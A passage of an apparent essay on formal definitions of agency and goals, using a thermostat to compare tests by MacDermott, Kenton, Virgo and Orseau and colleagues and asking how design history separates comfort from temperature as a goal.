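| MacDermott and colleagues | Variables, possible goals and usual circumstances | Up to 0.69 for a room near 20 °C |
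| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, and which changes to make | Not an agent by itself |
| Virgo and colleagues | Boundary, hypotheses and a model of the inputs | More than one consistent set of beliefs |

A heating system also has the function of keeping people comfortable. None of these tests has a separate category for functions, but we can test comfort as a candidate goal. If people are comfortable when the room is near 20 °C, the best action for comfort is always the best action for that temperature. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues therefore gives the same result for either goal.

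The score of MacDermott and colleagues has the same limitation. They prove that if a choice affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the intermediate variable scores at least as high as the outcome. The thermostat affects comfort only through the room's temperature, so comfort can't score higher than temperature, but it can score just as high. Even if nobody is at home half the time, a thermostat that can't detect whether anyone is there still provides the most comfort it can by keeping the room at 20 °C. Comfort therefore still gets the maximum score of 0.69, even though the thermostat never corrects for discomfort.

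The test by Kenton and colleagues works better if we include the process that created the thermostat. They point out that if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its creation process together do count as an agent. If a warm room no longer made anyone comfortable, the designers would presumably stop caring how the heater affected the room, which suggests that they valued its temperature only as a means to comfort. If we add sales as a variable, comfort may turn out to be only a means to sales. But the test can still separate comfort from temperature, which we can't do from the thermostat's behaviour alone.

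The test also distinguishes a thermostat bought in a shop from an identical one assembled by a storm in a scrapyard. The storm would have assembled the same thermostat even if the heater had cooled the room. So the accidental thermostat isn't an agent, even when considered together with its creation process, although it keeps its room at 20 °C just as well. Theories that base functions on design or selection lead to the same conclusion. The reasoning seems to extend to sweat glands, because natural selection would probably not have favoured sweating if wet skin had made animals hotter.

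Virgo and colleagues also allow that a designer's intention or a history of selection could single out one interpretation of a machine. For a thermostat, this would favour the interpretation about the room, since manufacturers make thermostats to control room temperature.

None of this is enough to identify a malfunction. If a thermostat leaves the factory with its switch jammed closed, an experimenter who examines only that thermostat cannot tell whether its designers meant it to control a heater or a cooler, because the switch would be closed either way. The experimenter would have to examine the design, and would then need a reason to judge this thermostat by it.
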